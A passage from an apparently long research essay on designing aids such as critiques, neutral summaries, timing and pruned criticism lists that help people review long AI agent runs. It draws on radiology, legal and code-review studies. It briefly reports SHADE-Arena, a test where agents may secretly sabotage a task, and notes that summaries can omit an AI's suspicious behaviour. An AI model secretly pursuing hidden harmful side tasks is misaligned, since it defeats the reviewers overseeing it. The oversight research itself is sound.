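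The method failed completely on deception. The model divided the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, into small questions for people to answer, but none of them was about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. A neutral summary can also cover the topic and leave out the suspicious behavior.

On SHADE-Arena, a test in which AI agents may secretly carry out a harmful side task, laypeople were right 42% of the time and GPT-5-mini 58%, but they made different mistakes. People recognised actions that resembled everyday fraud, while the model was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. A critic model and a human reviewer could therefore each catch flaws that the other would miss.

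### Which feature makes the difference

The formats in these experiments combine the three features in different ways.

| Format | Selects evidence | Names a suspected flaw | Gives a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart or cited summary (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Yes | No | No, but the summary justifies the answer |
| Requirements and assumptions (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | Yes | Sometimes | On each requirement |
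| Search results and quotes (Jain and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdicts (Jain and colleagues) | Yes | If the assistant finds one | Yes |
| Questions for further research (Recchia and colleagues) | Only suggests where to look | No | No, but everyone saw the AI's answer |
| Arguments for both answers (Recchia and colleagues) | Partly | Yes, on both sides | No |
| Two candidate answers (Xu and colleagues) | Partly | No | Narrows the choice to two |

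The best evidence that selecting information helps reviewers comes from fact-checking. Raters with only search results did about as well as raters without help, and those who also got the relevant quotes did better. Both the results and the quotes came from the same search, so the improvement, if real, came from picking out the right few sentences. Selection isn't always useful, though, since the flowchart also selected steps and mostly made the agent's plan look sensible.

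Verdicts are riskier, especially with supporting material. Raters over-relied significantly on the assistant's overall verdict on a sentence when they saw it with reasoning or a confidence score, but not when they saw it alone. A plausible argument can persuade people of something false. For the same reason, ticks on a checklist may do more harm when they come with a requirement and an explanation.

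When a critique omits its writer's verdict, the reader may reach a different one. Wang and colleagues also asked an AI model to infer scores from critiques that people had written. The model inferred a 6, a score for acceptance, from a critique whose writer had rejected the paper with a 3. It also flagged that critique as superficial and inaccurate, so the critique's poor quality may partly explain the difference.

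None of these experiments isolates the effect of naming a flaw, which is the main difference between a critique and a neutral summary. When the checklist marked a requirement as unmet, it also gave a kind of verdict and linked to the evidence. The arguments for both answers criticised the right answer as well as the wrong one. The assistant's reasoning always came from the same process as its verdict, so when the assistant alleged a flaw that didn't exist, the rest of its output tended to support the mistake.

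A cleaner test would keep the evidence constant. One group of statisticians would read "Step 143 deletes 2,000 rows with blank earnings," and another would read the same sentence plus "This may bias the result, because a blank can mean that the person earned nothing." Both groups would get the same link to the code and no overall verdict, and some of the alleged flaws would be false alarms. The results could replace two guesses in the simple model, that reviewers recognise an unmarked detail as a problem 60% of the time and confirm a listed flaw 85% of the time.

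## Combining summaries, critiques and evidence

The statistician could get both a neutral summary and a critique. Somebody would still have to decide when she sees the critique, what evidence comes with each item, and which items to leave out. Nobody seems to have tested a complete package like this on long AI work, so the evidence on each decision comes from a different field.

### Before, during or after the reviewer's own reading

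Timing has had the most attention in radiology. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* distinguishes AI as a concurrent reader, whose results the radiologist can see while interpreting the images, from AI as a second reader, which the radiologist switches on afterwards.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested when to show veterinary radiologists an AI's flags. The 19 radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the flags from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the flags and could revise it.

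| | Flags from the start | Flags after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Confirmed a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Seeing the flags early slightly improved accuracy when the AI was right and slightly reduced it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy was nearly the same. The study was too small to establish differences of this size. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average, so the provisional diagnosis didn't add time.

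Radiologists who had committed to a diagnosis hardly ever changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, or about 5% of the judgements where they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were (94% against 90%), which implies that it was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. A critique may therefore have little effect if reviewers see it after they have reached a verdict.

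Timing mattered least for findings that needed immediate care. Radiologists confirmed 67% of the AI's flags for these findings when they saw the flags early and 65% when they saw them late. For less urgent findings, they confirmed 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing the main results, and suggest that participants may have put more effort into the urgent findings. If so, a reviewer might also be harder to sway on a decisive flaw than on a minor one.

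Anchoring can be much stronger than this. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists' estimates with AI help were about halfway between their own independent estimates and the AI's, whether or not the AI's were better.

*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment* found two studies of lung nodules on CT scans that directly compared showing the AI's marks from the start with showing them after the radiologist's own reading. Radiologists detected about two percentage points more of the nodules when the marks came afterwards, but they were faster with the marks on screen from the start. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled reading times from a few studies and found that marks shown afterwards added 78 seconds per scan, while marks shown during the reading saved 11 seconds.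 Both estimates are too uncertain to rule out no effect.

An experiment with laypeople supports waiting more strongly. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two well-known brain teasers. Those without help got 33% right, those who could consult ChatGPT immediately got 49%, and those who could consult it only after trying on their own got 67%. People who tried first also consulted ChatGPT about twice as often as those with immediate access. But its answers were always correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether trying first protects people from bad advice. The statistician is also more like a radiologist with nine years' experience, who has less reason to ask for help than a layperson who has just guessed at a brain teaser.

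The evidence weakly favours some unaided reading before the critique, as Tufano and colleagues also recommend for code. No trial appears to have compared reading the code first with reading the critique first in code review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for controlled experiments on a related choice, between warnings that appear unprompted and explanations on demand.

### Summaries at the start

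A neutral summary can also sway a reader who sees it first. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people to judge four Amazon products from a description, customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews. The summary had more influence on people who read it before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants said the reviews were more helpful, and they often underestimated how much the summary had affected them. But these summaries openly praised or criticised the product, so a plain list of steps might sway readers less.

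Software developers often want a summary first. For *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues ran a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, in which ten employees each reviewed two of the company's pull requests. For one, the AI assistant began with a summary of the changes that also pointed out possible concerns. For the other, it only answered questions, and the researchers encouraged specific questions over requests for a general summary. They designed the second version partly to avoid the narrower attention that Tufano and colleagues had found.

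Most participants preferred the overview at the start, especially for large, unfamiliar or low-risk changes. Some preferred help on request when they knew the code well or wanted full control of the review.

These preferences don't measure how well participants detected errors, because the researchers didn't plant any or count the bugs participants missed. Participants liked the overview most for large and unfamiliar changes, where it would also be hardest to notice that something was missing. The overview combined a neutral summary with a critique, so we can't tell which they valued. Some participants had trouble separating important findings from minor ones when the text was long.

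One participant worried about focusing on the AI's suggestions and missing other problems. This participant proposed having the AI summarise the code first, then looking for issues alone, and only afterwards asking the AI whether there were any more.

Keeping the critique closed until then may also save time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which reviewers took longer when they could see AI-written fixes for the problems they had raised, because they felt responsible for checking the fixes. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes on the reviewers' screens.

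### Requirements with citations

Evidence without a verdict helped fact-checkers in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. A study of court cases tested evidence together with a verdict on each requirement.

If a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask the court for a default judgment. The Superior Court of Los Angeles handles up to 30,000 such requests a year in debt collection cases, and its attorneys spend about four minutes checking each one against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 granted requests and found that the court should have refused 4% of them outright.

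They then built an AI assistant that goes through seven requirements. For each, it finds the relevant pages, copies out quotes and tables, and discards any that a program can't locate in the original files. After that, it writes "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that links to the passages.

In the experiment, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases after 80 minutes of training, with at most ten minutes per case. The control group had the same files and checklist, but no recommendations or citations. The table leaves out two requirements that every case met. The numbers of defects caught are calculated from the paper's percentages.

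| Requirement | Accuracy without and with AI | Fewer errors | Time saved | Defects caught without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78%, 88% | 47% | 34% | 29 and 31 of 32 |
| Balance of the debt | 86%, 95% | 62% | 30% | 11 and 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's address | 85%, 92% | 48% | 31% | 13 and 12 of 19 |
| Chain of ownership | 88%, 93% | 44% (not significant) | 18% (not significant) | 3 and 3 of 6 |
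| Request matches the complaint | 90%, 91% | 5% (not significant) | 24% | 11 and 17 of 18 |

The first three rows contain the study's best-known results, but the assistant hardly helped students catch more defects on those requirements. The paper's figures imply that total errors fell from about 105 to 51, mostly because wrong rejections of sound cases fell from about 93 to 41. Missed defects fell only from 12 to 10. In the 11 cases that the court should have refused outright, students caught the problem in 8 without the assistant and in 9 with it.

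In the last row, by contrast, accuracy barely changed, but students with the assistant caught six more defects and wrongly rejected about five more sound cases. (The paper's text gives the difference in defects caught as only one or two cases, which doesn't match its percentages.) Accuracy alone can therefore hide a large change in how many defects reviewers catch.

The study has other limits. The main comparison covers 204 case reviews per group, the work of only 17 students, so it seems to include about half of the participants. No group got recommendations without citations, so the benefit may not come from the citations. The control group had more time than court staff and a checklist that the court doesn't normally use, which probably made the assistant look less helpful than it would be in practice.

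Worledge and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This is one of the few direct comparisons of a summary with another aid, but highlights aren't critiques, because they don't indicate that anything is wrong.

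#### Why a fixed list makes review easier

The students get their questions from the law, so they know that they need the date of the last payment and that they have finished once they have checked every requirement. If a document is missing, they can see that a requirement has no evidence, even though there is no passage to quote.

The statistician has no such list, so someone has to think to ask what the agent did with blank earnings. A company could write down questions that apply to most data analyses, such as how many rows the agent removed, from which groups, and why. Asking them would reveal the deletion at step 143 and might reveal some of the omissions that critics tend to miss, but it wouldn't reveal a flaw that nobody had thought to ask about.

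### Removing criticisms that don't hold up

A critique can reach the reviewer before anyone has checked its items. In *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied AI reviews of AI papers. In reviews designed to find as many problems as possible, the system had not yet supported, narrowed or rejected 96.3% of the criticisms, which doesn't mean they were wrong. An earlier revision method left all of these unchecked criticisms unchanged because it reconsidered only criticisms that already had a provisional outcome.

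Zhang and colleagues' own system, EquiReview-R, revises the existing list before it searches for anything new.

1. For each criticism, it records the alleged flaw, its location, the strongest evidence for and against it, and what would settle the question.
2. It keeps criticisms that the evidence supports and narrows those that claim too much. It removes refuted criticisms, duplicates and points that the paper already answers, but keeps a record of them. If the evidence doesn't settle a serious criticism, the item has to stay visible.
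3. It searches the paper twice for missing flaws, once without seeing the revised list and once with the list, to look for aspects the list doesn't cover.
4. It adds new criticisms that are valid and important, and merges duplicates.
5. It stops, continues with another round or defers to a person. Unless it stops, it also states what is unresolved and what evidence is missing.

Suppose a critic alleges that the authors used their test data to choose a model. The system shouldn't drop the allegation just because the paper describes a separate test set. It looks for the passage on model selection, and may narrow the allegation to "the paper doesn't explain how the authors chose the model."

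The researchers tested EquiReview-R on 271 new papers. They compared it with E3, an existing AI reviewer, and with a version of E3 that matched EquiReview-R's computation but used it to find more criticisms.

| | E3 | E3 with more computation | EquiReview-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with an unjustified major criticism | 15.5% | 17.3% | 8.1% |
| Papers with a major omission | 14.4% | 13.7% | 12.5% |
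| Known issues covered | 95.4% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Criticisms shown per paper | 17.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |

Pruning roughly halved the share of papers that received an unjustified major criticism and shortened the list by almost five items. At four minutes per item, the statistician would need 52 minutes instead of 70. EquiReview-R covered slightly less than ordinary E3, a difference small enough to be noise, but it needed about three times as many model calls. In a separate test with inserted flaws, EquiReview-R found 95.8% of them, while the version of E3 with more computation found 96.7%.

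No human reviewer used these lists, and AI models also judged the results. All three judges were versions of GPT-5.6, so they may make the same mistakes, and the two main judges agreed only moderately on whether a criticism was major. The system also can't reliably confirm that nothing major is missing. It stopped on its own for 142 papers, and the judges found a major omission in 8 of them.

Pruning should remove both false alarms from the invented critique, but it could also remove the one item that matters, which concerns the deletion at step 143. If the agent had written "remove incomplete records" next to that deletion, a crude system might count the comment as an answer to the criticism. The reviewer should therefore be able to open the rejected items.

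### A packet for the 200-step run

The following packet divides the statistician's hour between the two aids and her own search.

The reviewer first spends five minutes reading an outline of the work. The agent merged two earnings files (step 61), removed rows (step 143), compared average earnings and ran a regression. After the merge, the table had 10,000 rows, 5,000 of them for people with a place in the programme. The final table has 8,000 rows, 3,500 of them for people with a place. The reviewer then searches for 20 minutes with the critique closed, writing down doubts and the steps they opened, but doesn't decide on a verdict yet. The next 25 minutes are for the critique. The first problem listed could reverse the conclusion. At step 143, the agent deleted 2,000 rows with blank earnings, and the report doesn't mention it. It is unresolved whether a blank means that the person earned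 nothing, but the city's records should show this. The other three problems are minor. The average ages on pages 3 and 6 differ, the vertical axis on page 12 starts at $20,000, and a claim about employers on page 27 has no source. The reviewer can also open two objections that were rejected after checking, about a missing duplicate check and a missing home district. The critic didn't read the city's records or the appendix tables, rerun the code, or look for tests that the agent should have run. In the last 10 minutes, the reviewer follows up their own doubts or something that the critic didn't check, then gives a verdict.

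The outline replaces "cleaned the merged data" with row counts, which a program can extract from the trace. The counts show that 1,500 of the 2,000 missing rows belong to people in the programme, so the reviewer may become suspicious before she opens the critique. A template that always reports row counts would include these numbers even if nobody knew about the flaw.

Each part of the packet has some support, except for the division of time.

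| Part | Evidence | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Outline first | Most participants in the study by Aðalsteinsson and colleagues liked an overview | Row counts without a conclusion should sway her less |
| Search before the critique | Small differences in radiology, mostly in favour of waiting | The same holds for long AI work, and noting doubts commits her less than a verdict |
| Links to steps | Quotes helped fact-checkers, and Sun and colleagues found that developers acted more often on concise comments with code | Links help even when she has to combine several passages |
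| Most serious item first | Code review agents ranked the bugs they found well | Critics of data analyses can do the same |
| Rejected items hidden | AI judges found fewer unjustified criticisms after pruning | Human reviewers catch more with the shorter list |
| List of what the critic didn't check | Agents often leave files unread without saying so | She uses the list to choose where to look |
| Minutes for each part | None | All of it |

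In the simple model, if searching first raised her chance of finding an unlisted flaw from 10% to 30%, her chance of catching the decisive flaw would rise from 62.5% to 68.5%. The gain would be larger with a weaker critic. This is a rough estimate, and the true gain is probably smaller because she has only half an hour for her own search.

The early search could also make her more likely to dismiss the critique, as the veterinary radiologists' few revisions suggest. The gain would disappear if her chance of confirming a listed flaw fell from 85% to 76%.
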